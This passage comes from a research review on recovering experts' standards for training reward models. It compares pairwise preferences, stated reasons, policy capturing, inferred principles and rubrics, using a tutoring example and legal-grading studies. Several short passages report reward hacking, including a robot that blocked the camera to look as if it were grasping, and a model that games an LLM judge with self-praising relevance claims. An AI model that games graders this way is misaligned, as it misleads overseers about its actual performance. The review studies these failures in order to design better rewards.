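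The errors that training magnifies often come from the confounded features described above. Hwang and colleagues call this "Causal Goodhart", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. If the reward model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, training will produce longer responses. Developers can limit the damage with a stronger penalty or fresh comparisons, but Liu and colleagues still list such exploitation as a risk of ordinary reward models. Written criteria don't remove the problem either, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical rubrics.

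Sometimes the problem is the person's choices. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp them. The reward model had correctly learned what the judges approved of. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Similarly, a tutor may approve of a question that looks like good teaching but leaves the pupil confused. She would need to see what the pupil does next to notice the confusion.

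### Asking which feature decided the choice

People can give more information than a bare choice without giving a full explanation. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared two ways of driving a simulated car and also said which feature was most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Naming one of seven features can supply up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for the choice.

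More importantly, it supplies a different kind of information. Basu and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to name a feature if it matters more to her and if the two options differ more on it:

P(names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference on f).

Here β measures how reliably she identifies the feature. Suppose β is 1 and, as before, the better-reasoned reply in each pair is always longer. If only reasoning matters to the tutor, with a weight of 1.1, she names it with probability 0.75. If only length matters, with the same weight, she names reasoning with probability 0.25. One answer of "reasoning" therefore triples the odds of the first explanation over the second. Comparisons alone could not change those odds, however many she made on those pairs.

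Ten students each answered 20 questions of both types, and Basu and colleagues trained one reward function on each set. In ten new driving situations, the students preferred the driving produced by the reward function trained on the richer questions 74% of the time. They could skip the question about features when they were unsure, an option that had improved learning in simulations. Part of the gain may have come from the choice of pairs, because the richer method selected pairs that differed on only a few features and were probably easier to compare.

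Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learned from what people leave out when they explain a preference. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant. It creates a new training example in which the two mushrooms swap weights but the preference stays the same. The person also says which mushroom is better on individual features. In simulations, combining these steps produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered.

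The method also learned faster than comparisons alone in a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who used the full method didn't take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. A larger limitation for eliciting experts' unstated standards is that Peng and colleagues gave participants the scoring rule and taught them to apply it. The study shows that people can pass on reasons they already know, but it didn't test whether they can find the reasons behind their own judgments.

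If warmth affects the tutor's choices but she never mentions it, Peng and colleagues' method would swap the tones of a warm reply and a brusque one and treat her preference as unchanged. The swap is also hard to make in text, as they acknowledge.

More recent methods let people give reasons in ordinary language. Hwang and colleagues divide the score into a part related to the stated reason and a remainder. Their strict version trains the model to attribute the whole preference to the stated reason, while a looser version only encourages it to give the reason more weight than the remainder. On test data changed so that misleading features such as colour no longer matched the right choice, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The looser version seems safer for a tutor who can name only part of what she sees. Spangher and colleagues' result on emphasising stated criteria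 supports the same conclusion.

Some reported gains do not show that reasons help. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) added tags such as "safe clearance" to 350 comparisons of robot routes. The robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, but the 67.5% is for a robot trained without any human preferences, so the tags may have contributed little of the gain. For language models, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects each person's choice, a written reason, and labels for whether each answer leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant.

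Here too, the developer should record the tutor's choice before asking for a reason, and let her answer "I don't know". Her reason can then count as evidence without overriding her choice. But Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that many existing datasets contain only the choices. Anyone who wants written criteria from those datasets has to infer them.

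## Recovering written criteria from experts' choices and comments

By the 1950s, psychologists were using regression to infer experts' criteria from their verdicts, and language models can now read the cases and propose criteria in words. These methods usually predict choices better than chance, but a criterion that predicts a choice may not be the reason the expert made it.

### Judgment analysis

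Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, describes an expert's verdict as a weighted sum of cues:

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

Here J is the verdict, each X is a cue and each b is its weight. The analyst records the cues for many cases, collects the expert's verdicts, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict those verdicts. For the tutor, the analyst might code 100 replies for length, warmth and how much work they leave the pupil, then fit the weights to her ratings. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, tried this with people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. The fitted sum correlated at 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with another's.

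A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most psychotic, using 11 personality-test scores. He fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The margin was small, with a typical correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists.

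Goldberg thinks the models did better because people are inconsistent. A tired or bored psychologist may rate the same patient differently on two days, while the model always applies the same weights. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the inconsistency, and gave a better result (0.35) than the typical model. In a meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) again found that models did better than the judges they copied, especially in studies with an objective measure of the right decision. Such comparisons depend on how the analyst combines the studies. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue that earlier meta-analyses had not corrected properly for differences in study design.

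The overseer's judgment is the standard for tutoring replies, so there is no diagnosis to check it against. A model can't be more accurate than she is, but it can help find verdicts that are inconsistent with her others. The analyst can show her those cases again and ask whether she made a mistake or noticed something the model leaves out.

The exact weights often matter little for prediction. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that models with random weights predicted outcomes better than real judges, provided each cue counted in the right direction. His 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* discusses giving every cue the same weight, a method that helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use. But if many sets of weights predict about equally well, someone trying to recover an expert's standard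 can't tell from good predictions which set the expert uses.

### What experts know about their own weights

Hoffman also asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. One judge's points closely matched the fitted weights, while another's clearly differed from them on three of the nine cues.

A psychologist whom Hoffman calls D gave a much more elaborate account of how he rated people's sociability from eight test scores. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs and that extreme scores counted more than middling ones. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. D had also overstated the weight he gave the paired scores, so fitted weights would have reproduced his ratings better than the weights he stated. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves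 as more complex than they are, but cautioned that D was only one person.

According to *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, people without special training also seem to judge credibility by different factors from those they say they would use.

An expert's weights can also change with the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, 28 Irish general practitioners judged patients with back pain. The fitted models explained an average of 78% of the variation in their judgments of current severity and 71% for future disability. Mobility and current pain counted for more in the severity judgments, and the patient's motivation counted for more in the disability judgments. Similarly, the tutor's weights for "Which reply is better?" may not apply to "Which reply will help this pupil next week?"

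When stated and fitted weights differ, the regression may be misleading. Hoffman gives an example in which a judge's verdicts correlate at 0.4 with one cue and not at all with a second, while the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. Regression gives the second cue a weight of −0.57 because that cue helps cancel the part of the first cue unrelated to the verdict. The weight would be the same if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the verdict, then dividing by the squared correlation for the whole model. The second cue's share is then zero.

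No such correction can supply a cue that the analyst forgot to code. If nobody records whether a reply fits the pupil's particular mistake, regression will attribute the effect of that fit to any recorded cues that correlate with it.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Language models can suggest cues that the analyst hasn't thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles. They start with pairwise comparisons and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. Their program has five steps (the tutor's examples are illustrations):

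| Step | What happens | Example for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | A language model reads one pair and the choice, and suggests principles that would explain it | "Select the reply that asks a question"; "Select the reply that doesn't mention 56" |
| Cluster | The program groups principles with similar meanings | "Asks a question" joins "invites the pupil to respond" |
| Subsample | It keeps one principle from each group at random | It keeps "asks a question" |
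| Test | A language model decides which reply each principle favours in every pair, or that the principle doesn't apply | "Doesn't mention 56" applies to hardly any other pupil |
| Filter | The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to under 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones | "Asks a question" survives |

Findeis and colleagues tested the finished list by having a language model use it to predict choices on new pairs. They used 65 human comparisons to derive the list and another 65 to test it. The model did about as well without the list, because its default choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences.

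The team therefore reversed every choice and ran the program again. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices by default and 66% with the new list. This is better evidence that the principles contain information from the data, although a list could produce much of this improvement simply by favouring unhelpful answers.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many proposed principles were too specific, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. They asked for more general principles, kept the most typical one in each cluster instead of a random one, and in a further version derived principles from several similar pairs at once. On choices about harmlessness, accuracy was 60.65% before these changes and 60.75% after all of them. A list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to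 dogs, scored 56.6% on the same test. The recovered principles therefore raised accuracy by only about four percentage points over irrelevant ones, and the judge's own preferences probably explain much of the remaining accuracy.

On a different dataset, Henneking and Beger raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.8% by also giving the model that proposes principles numerical ratings of the two answers. It may be worth asking the tutor how much better one reply is, as well as which one she prefers.

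### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose the analyst turns the first four constructs in the tutor's grid into principles: prefer the reply that makes the pupil find the answer, the briefer reply, the warmer reply and the clearer reply. Reply D, which says "not quite" and asks the pupil to look again, beats reply A on every principle except warmth. The tutor still prefers A, which asks for 6 times 9 and then the total.

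If each principle gets one vote, reply D beats reply A, though the tutor prefers A. If warmth takes priority, A beats D, but so does reply B, which gives the pupil the answer and which the tutor rates far below D. Each rule gets one of these two comparisons wrong, and the list doesn't include a way to combine the principles.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters. They separate the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is usually a language model that reads the whole list of principles, so nobody can see how it resolves conflicts between them.

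They compared this LLM judge with a simple majority vote, using the same principles for both, across three datasets and six models. They then refined the principles by discarding those that rarely applied or were often wrong on a small sample, and by rewriting borderline ones using cases where each had succeeded and failed. They repeated the test with the refined principles.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
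|---|---|---|
| Choices the LLM judge reproduced | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices the majority vote reproduced | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The same list therefore led to different verdicts in about a quarter of cases. Refining the list helped the majority vote much more than it helped the judge, which suggests that the judge had been filling gaps in the original list with its own preferences and that some of its accuracy did not come from the principles.

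The wording of the principles also left room for disagreement. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so random variation explains much of the disagreement, but not all. Refinement barely improved agreement.

Clifford and colleagues also tried decision trees, which reach a verdict through a series of branching questions, but these did worse than majority voting. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which comes to 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree that reproduces a strict order of priority needs only 2d + 1, or 59. A tree small enough to read therefore tends to make an expert who weighs many considerations look as if she follows a few priorities.

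### Rubrics for individual tasks

A principle that suits one task may be useless for another, so some researchers train models to write a new rubric for each task. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided which report was better. The team then trained a model to write a rubric for each research question. The model earned a reward of +1 if the preferred report scored higher under its rubric, and −1 otherwise. The reward also included a language model's assessment of the rubric and a penalty for faulty formatting.

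| Rubric | Experts' choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| A rubric for each question, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| A rubric for each question, by the trained model | 65.7% |

Any two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit, and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous cases. However, the rubrics had to match the majority of three experts, which is a steadier target than one expert's opinion. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, which implies that each one matched the majority about 86% of the time (including her own vote). The rubrics may therefore have more room to improve than 71.4% suggests.

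A model can judge less accurately when it uses a rubric it wrote without learning from anyone's choices. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on RewardBench 2, which requires picking the best of several answers. The small model Qwen3-8B was right 57.0% of the time without a rubric but only 50.6% when it first wrote one. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed, going from 68.3% to 68.7%. But a smaller model doesn't always do worse with its own rubrics. In Lv and colleagues' test, they raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5%.

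When another language model classified Qwen3-8B's failures, 34.2% involved missing criteria and 24.1% involved criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. Yue and colleagues attribute these failures to writing the rubric from the question without seeing the answers. A rubric for 6 times 9 + 2 might require a correct result and a clear explanation but overlook that one of the answers leaves the pupil nothing to do.

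Their alternative is a set of reusable instructions for each field, learned from 100 cases with known answers. Unlike a flat list of criteria, the instructions also describe how to compare answers and what takes priority. The program tries several versions and keeps the one that works best. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5%. Some of the gain may come from learning from the 100 cases and choosing among versions, so the result doesn't show that adding a procedure is enough by itself.

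Liu and colleagues have a language model describe the chosen and rejected answers, quoting evidence from each, and turn the differences into a short rubric. They keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it makes the recorded choice. They used 3,000 examples to train a model to write such rubrics. With that model's rubrics, a judge that had no further training picked the better answer in 81.1% of the hard RM-Bench pairs, in which the worse answer is wordier.

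They call the differences "causal" factors, but a language model names them after being told which answer won, and they don't test whether changing a factor changes the choice. A mistaken reason that happens to favour the right answer would pass their filter. When they deleted one or two criteria from the rubrics in an existing dataset and retrained the reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points, so accuracy is a weak test of any single criterion.

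### Adding criteria during training

A rubric can also become incomplete during training, as the model develops behaviors that nobody would have written a criterion against beforehand. For example, it might start opening its answers with claims such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead an LLM judge to give it undeserved credit for relevance.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubric as training proceeds. For each prompt, the method pairs answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version of it. Another language model reads each pair alongside the existing rubric and writes criteria for any important differences the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, the method adds the new criteria to the rubric, and the model trains on the combined score. Eight pairs of answers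 typically produce about eight new criteria.

They justify this with a bound on the training error. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Let g be the direction and size of the next training step. Then

‖g(true) − g(rubric)‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the unlisted criteria),

where S measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in the model. The reason is that each criterion is either met or not, so the rubric's score for an answer can't be wrong by more than the total weight of the criteria it omits.

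For example, the tutor's first rubric gave 10 points to the reply that tells the pupil the answer and 4 to the reply that asks a question. Suppose that leaving the pupil to find the answer is really worth another 7 points, that the model chooses each reply with equal probability, and that a single number controls this choice. S is then 0.5.

| | Telling reply | Asking reply | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
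| Rubric | 10 points | 4 points | 0.25 × (10 − 4) = +1.5, towards telling |
| True value | 10 points | 11 points | 0.25 × (10 − 11) = −0.25, towards asking |

The error is 1.75, which is within the limit of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 but enough to push training in the wrong direction. Adding the missing criterion with the right weight would reduce both the error and the limit to zero. The limit assumes that the listed criteria have the right weights and that the judge applies them correctly. Adding a criterion that the tutor doesn't care about would introduce a new error.

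Rezaei and colleagues report improvements over training with fixed human-written rubrics on public tests. The largest was on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but with a correction for answer length it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Having the language model write criteria by comparing two answers worked better than having it write them from one answer at a time, which gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.1%.

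In this procedure, no expert chooses the better answer, so the new criteria come from a language model's judgments of quality. For a tutoring model, it would be safer to treat them as suggestions for the human tutor to accept, edit or reject.

### Learning from comments

Experts often comment on drafts as they work. Comments contain more information than choices, because the expert marks a passage and usually explains what is wrong with it. The tutor might highlight "56" in a reply and write "leave this for the pupil".

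*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turns collections of such comments into rubrics. A language model drafts a rubric from the comments, then uses it to predict the same comments from the passages they refer to. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 according to whether it raises the same concern as the real comment, in similar detail. The program revises the rubric based on the mismatches, repeats this for 10 rounds, and keeps the version that does best on a separate set of comments. The scores below come from a third set.

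| Tasks | Score without a rubric | Score with the learned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.93 |
| Seven tasks with synthetic comments | 2.16 | 4.60 |
| Research proposals, with real comments | 3.00 | 3.42 |
| Student essays, with real comments | 7.98 | 8.71 |

Most of the average gain comes from the synthetic tasks, where a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics. Those tasks therefore had a written standard to recover, which real reviewers may not have. The gain on research proposals was also smaller than the typical variation between runs without a rubric. The first draft of the rubric had already reached an average of 4.66, so the rounds of revision added little.

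Gemini 3.1 Pro both made the predictions and scored them, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check its scores against human judgment. They also told the model which passages the expert had commented on, so they didn't test whether the rubric helps predict which passages she would leave alone. What she accepts matters as much to a standard as what she objects to, and a tutoring project could ask its expert to mark acceptable passages as well. Researchers can also infer guidance from experts' own work, such as tutors' replies to pupils (a later section covers a test of this).

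### Whether a recovered criterion is the expert's reason

Hoffman pointed out in 1960 that a model could predict a judge's ratings perfectly and still not show how the judge reached them. If X + Y predicts the ratings, so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), because the two are equal when the scores are positive. He called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical formula but different structures.

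Those two formulas always agree, so choosing the wrong one would do no harm. The choice is riskier when criteria agree only on the cases collected so far. For example, "asks a question" and "leaves the pupil a number to find" might fit the same reply in every pair the tutor has judged. As with reasoning and length in the previous section, more pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate the two criteria. A model trained on the first could learn to give the answer and add "Does that make sense?"

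The analyst can separate the two criteria by writing pairs of replies in which they conflict. One reply might say, "6 times 9 is 54, and adding 2 gives 56. Does that make sense?" The other might say, "Work out 6 times 9 first, then add the 2." If the tutor prefers the second, that counts against "asks a question". Suppose one of the two criteria is right, and her choices match her real preference 75% of the time. Each independent choice multiplies the odds in favor of the criterion it supports by 3, so four choices in the same direction would multiply them by 81. But a third criterion, such as brevity, could explain the same choices unless the analyst controls for it.

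Researchers in other fields use the same approach. The study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* varies the cues across written cases to infer how each physician uses them. It notes that the fitted model can show which cues affected the judgment, but not necessarily what the physician was thinking. The health-information experiment randomly varied spelling errors and capital letters in the text and found that each fault made readers trust it less.

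A record of what the expert looked at can rule out some explanations of their choice. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* combines policy capturing with eye tracking to collect this kind of evidence. If the tutor never opened the pupil's earlier messages, they can't have influenced her choice, but a record that she opened them wouldn't prove that they did.

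The analyst should also show the expert the recovered criterion, along with cases where it contradicts her verdict. As with other explanations given afterwards, her agreement is better evidence that the criterion belongs in the specification than that it caused her choices. If controlled pairs show that she favours longer replies, but she says length shouldn't count, the analyst has found a cause of her choices that the model shouldn't copy. Findeis and colleagues propose using recovered principles to detect biases like this. The expert may also endorse a criterion that played no part in her past choices, and it can then go into the specification as a new decision.

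## Direct tests of stated criteria against comparisons and observed behaviour

An expert can state her standard, reveal it by choosing between outputs, or leave others to infer it from her own work. These methods are hard to test against each other because each defines good work differently. If rubric scores and pairwise choices conflict on a legal memo, only a separate measure of the memo's quality can show which is right.

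Yang and colleagues got round this by creating the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of commercial legal work owned by the company Harvey. The tasks include analysing a court's order and drafting a checklist for closing a deal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers, following a prompt that set six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness, to the same level in each answer. A method of judging does well if it ranks the answers in the intended order.

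Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task. The team recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared each possible pair. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

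| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs of answers in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Comparisons also beat rubric scores for all eight language models that the team tried as judges.

### Why the two measures differ so much

The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which a lawyer picked the intended answer. It was 66.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation is calculated after pooling the choices of all the lawyers who judged a task, so their individual errors can cancel out. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each had a 66.9% chance of picking the intended answer and their errors were independent, the majority would pick it about 93% of the time. The pooled choices put 91% of the pairs of levels in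 the intended order.

Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, and they put only 57% of the pairs of levels in the right order. Everyone scoring a task used the same rubric, and if a rubric doesn't capture the difference between two answers, adding more lawyers won't reveal it. The correlation is also coarse because there are only three levels. Without ties, a task scores 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 for any other order. Random orders would average zero, so 0.150 is close to chance.

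The result of 66.9% against 54.2% is more relevant to a single overseer, such as the tutor, than the correlation of 0.908, which describes what a developer could get from a panel.

How much time comparisons save also depends on how many outputs need ranking. Ranking three answers takes three scores or three comparisons, and comparisons were quicker because each one took less time. At the same pace, a lawyer could score 20 answers in about 95 minutes, but fully ranking them by comparison would take at least 62 comparisons in the worst case, or about two hours. Neither figure includes writing the rubric.

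### Length, ties and seniority

The better answers were also longer. A typical excellent answer had twice as many words as the intermediate one, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The excellent answers were unchanged, but Claude had rewritten the weaker ones to be longer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewriting.

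To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, suppose that being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent answer's win rate, that being shorter subtracts the same amount, and that all other differences add Q:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise, and the share due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

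Not all of this is bias, since a longer memo may cover more of the law, and Claude may have improved the weaker answers when it lengthened them. With length balanced, the calculation implies a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. But nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so length may also explain part of the rubrics' small success.

The simpler reason the rubrics did poorly is that answers from two different levels earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. When the points differed, the better answer was only slightly more likely to score higher. Excellent answers outscored intermediate ones on 14.1% of all comparisons between the two levels and scored lower on 10.5%. Similarly, a rubric that scored tutors' replies on politeness and accuracy would give nearly every reply the same marks.

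Harvey's experts designed the rubrics to check whether an answer served its purpose, not around the six qualities that Yang and colleagues later varied. Still, 80% of the items in five rubrics that the team examined related to those qualities, though mostly to completeness. Claude may have covered the required points even when told to write an intermediate answer. The study therefore shows that these rubrics were bad at distinguishing between these answers, and a rubric aimed at depth and nuance might have done better.

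Penalties caused another problem when GPT-5.4 did the scoring. It deducted an average of 3.0 points from excellent answers and 1.9 from intermediate ones, perhaps because longer answers contain more to criticise. Without the deductions, it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores made little difference.

Among lawyers with at least 20 years in practice, the win rate was only 5 percentage points higher for comparisons than for rubric scores, compared with 12.7 points overall. These lawyers chose the intended answer in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance. They may also have disagreed with the intended order, which came from a prompt and not from a lawyer. For example, a partner who reads memos all day might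 prefer the shorter one.

### Guidance from interviews and guidance from replies

Cho and colleagues tested whether one can learn more from experts' behaviour than from their explanations. They gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations that ended in a pupil's mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert teacher's reply. GPT-4o inferred the steps the experts were following and wrote them out as guidance. The team compared this guidance with Wang and colleagues' framework of three decisions, which came from interviews with four teachers. They also had GPT-4o write guidance without the conversations, and infer another version limited to three steps.

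In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes, then rated how useful, caring and human-sounding the replies were, from 0 to 10. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics received one kind of guidance or none, and each wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated how useful and caring these replies were, and the researchers measured how far the novices fell short of expert teachers.

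| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Inferred from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Inferred from conversations, any number of steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the unrestricted inferred guidance than with the interview framework. The inferred guidance also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by a further 0.517 points, and novices who used it scored about the same as the experts.

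Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but their breakdown of the scores suggests a more ordinary explanation. With the inferred guidance, GPT-4o's replies gained 0.448 points for caring but only 0.170 for usefulness, which was not statistically significant. Novices' replies gained 0.818 points for caring, again with no significant difference in usefulness.

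The inferred guidance has eight steps, which include acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start and ending with encouragement. About 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview framework, encouraging the pupil is one of about ten strategies to choose from. Most teachers could probably have told an interviewer to praise a pupil's attempt, so the model may not have found anything that experts can't put into words.

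The two kinds of guidance also differ in form. Wang and colleagues' lists of options don't match strategies to errors, so they work better for labelling a reply than for writing one. When GPT-4o had to fit the inferred guidance into three steps, that guidance no longer had a significant advantage over the framework in either experiment. A fuller record of the interviews, like the tutor's table of cues and rejected options, might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

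Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any expert replies did about as well as the interview framework, so the framework added little that the model could use and couldn't supply itself. When the team repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, inferred guidance again beat the framework. But guidance written without expert replies did about as well as inferred guidance, so the advantage is hard to attribute to experts' behaviour for those two models. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, produced better replies with the interview framework than with the guidance it had inferred.

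The scoring is another reason for caution. GPT-4o inferred the guidance, wrote the model replies and graded everything. Scores from another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave much the same results, but they may be biased in some of the same ways. On GPT-4o's scale, replies that used the best guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the expert teachers' own replies, and even replies written with no guidance scored only about 0.04 lower than the experts'. The model may write better replies than the teachers, or the scale may favour warm, complete sentences that a busy teacher doesn't type. The study didn't measure what the pupils learned, which would help to decide between these explanations.

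Some results suggest that the expert replies contained useful information. Scores were lower and less stable when GPT-4o inferred the guidance from only one to three conversations, and they rose with more conversations before levelling off. General tutoring tips from two college teaching sites matched the inferred guidance overall but scored 0.404 and 0.603 points lower for usefulness. Part of that difference may come from the subject rather than the experts, because the tips were not about mathematics.

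For the pupil who answered 99, the inferred guidance would have the tutor praise the effort, explain the concept, ask probing questions and offer an example. It omits the tutor's cue that 99 is not the usual mistake. The interview framework includes "guess" as a type of error but gives no way to recognise one.

### Evidence in favour of written criteria

Several training experiments favour rubrics, including two cited by Yang and colleagues. *Checklists Are Better than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. Instruction following suits rubrics because much of the standard is already in writing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in medicine and science, training with rubrics worked better than having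 a model rate answers directly or against a reference answer. This doesn't show that rubrics beat experts' comparisons, which were not the baseline.

Rubrics can also improve work that is harder to specify. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Another language model extracted research goals, and ten criteria for each goal, from thousands of published papers. A copy of the original model graded the plans against those criteria to provide the reward. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the extracted criteria.

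This shows that written criteria can capture enough of a standard to improve a model. It doesn't show that they capture more than choices would, because Goel and colleagues compared the trained model with its untrained version, not one trained on preferences. They also had to limit the length of the plans, because rubric rewards had made plans much longer in early experiments.

The evidence from grading is more direct. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews methods for grading open-ended legal answers and concludes that a task-specific rubric improves an LLM judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. In one study it describes, Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 students' scripts from four US law-school exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had their rubrics and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a basic prompt. Having it use the rubric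 to compare pairs of scripts brought no further improvement.

Rubrics can also help human graders agree. Strecker and colleagues studied a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale. Grades spread over 5.25 points in a group without a grading scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one.

These studies measure agreement with graders, while Yang and colleagues measured recovery of an order they had constructed. If a professor graded with the same rubric that GPT-5 received, the shared rubric accounts for some of the agreement. Nagl, who is developing a rubric-based judge for German law exams, objects that JudgmentBench varied all six qualities together. Real exam answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and a rubric records those differences well. Unlike a bare ranking, a rubric also gives students reasons they can contest.

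A task-specific rubric can still miss a fatal fault. Nagl describes a Polish study in which Karp and colleagues gave an LLM judge an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The LLM judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the committee had failed with scores of 8 to 37. The tutor's first rubric could have missed a fatal fault in the same way.

### Which part of a rubric does the work

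What graders call a rubric often includes an official answer, and this may matter more than the criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six low-cost model configurations grade answers to Taiwanese national exams. On 12 questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the grader:
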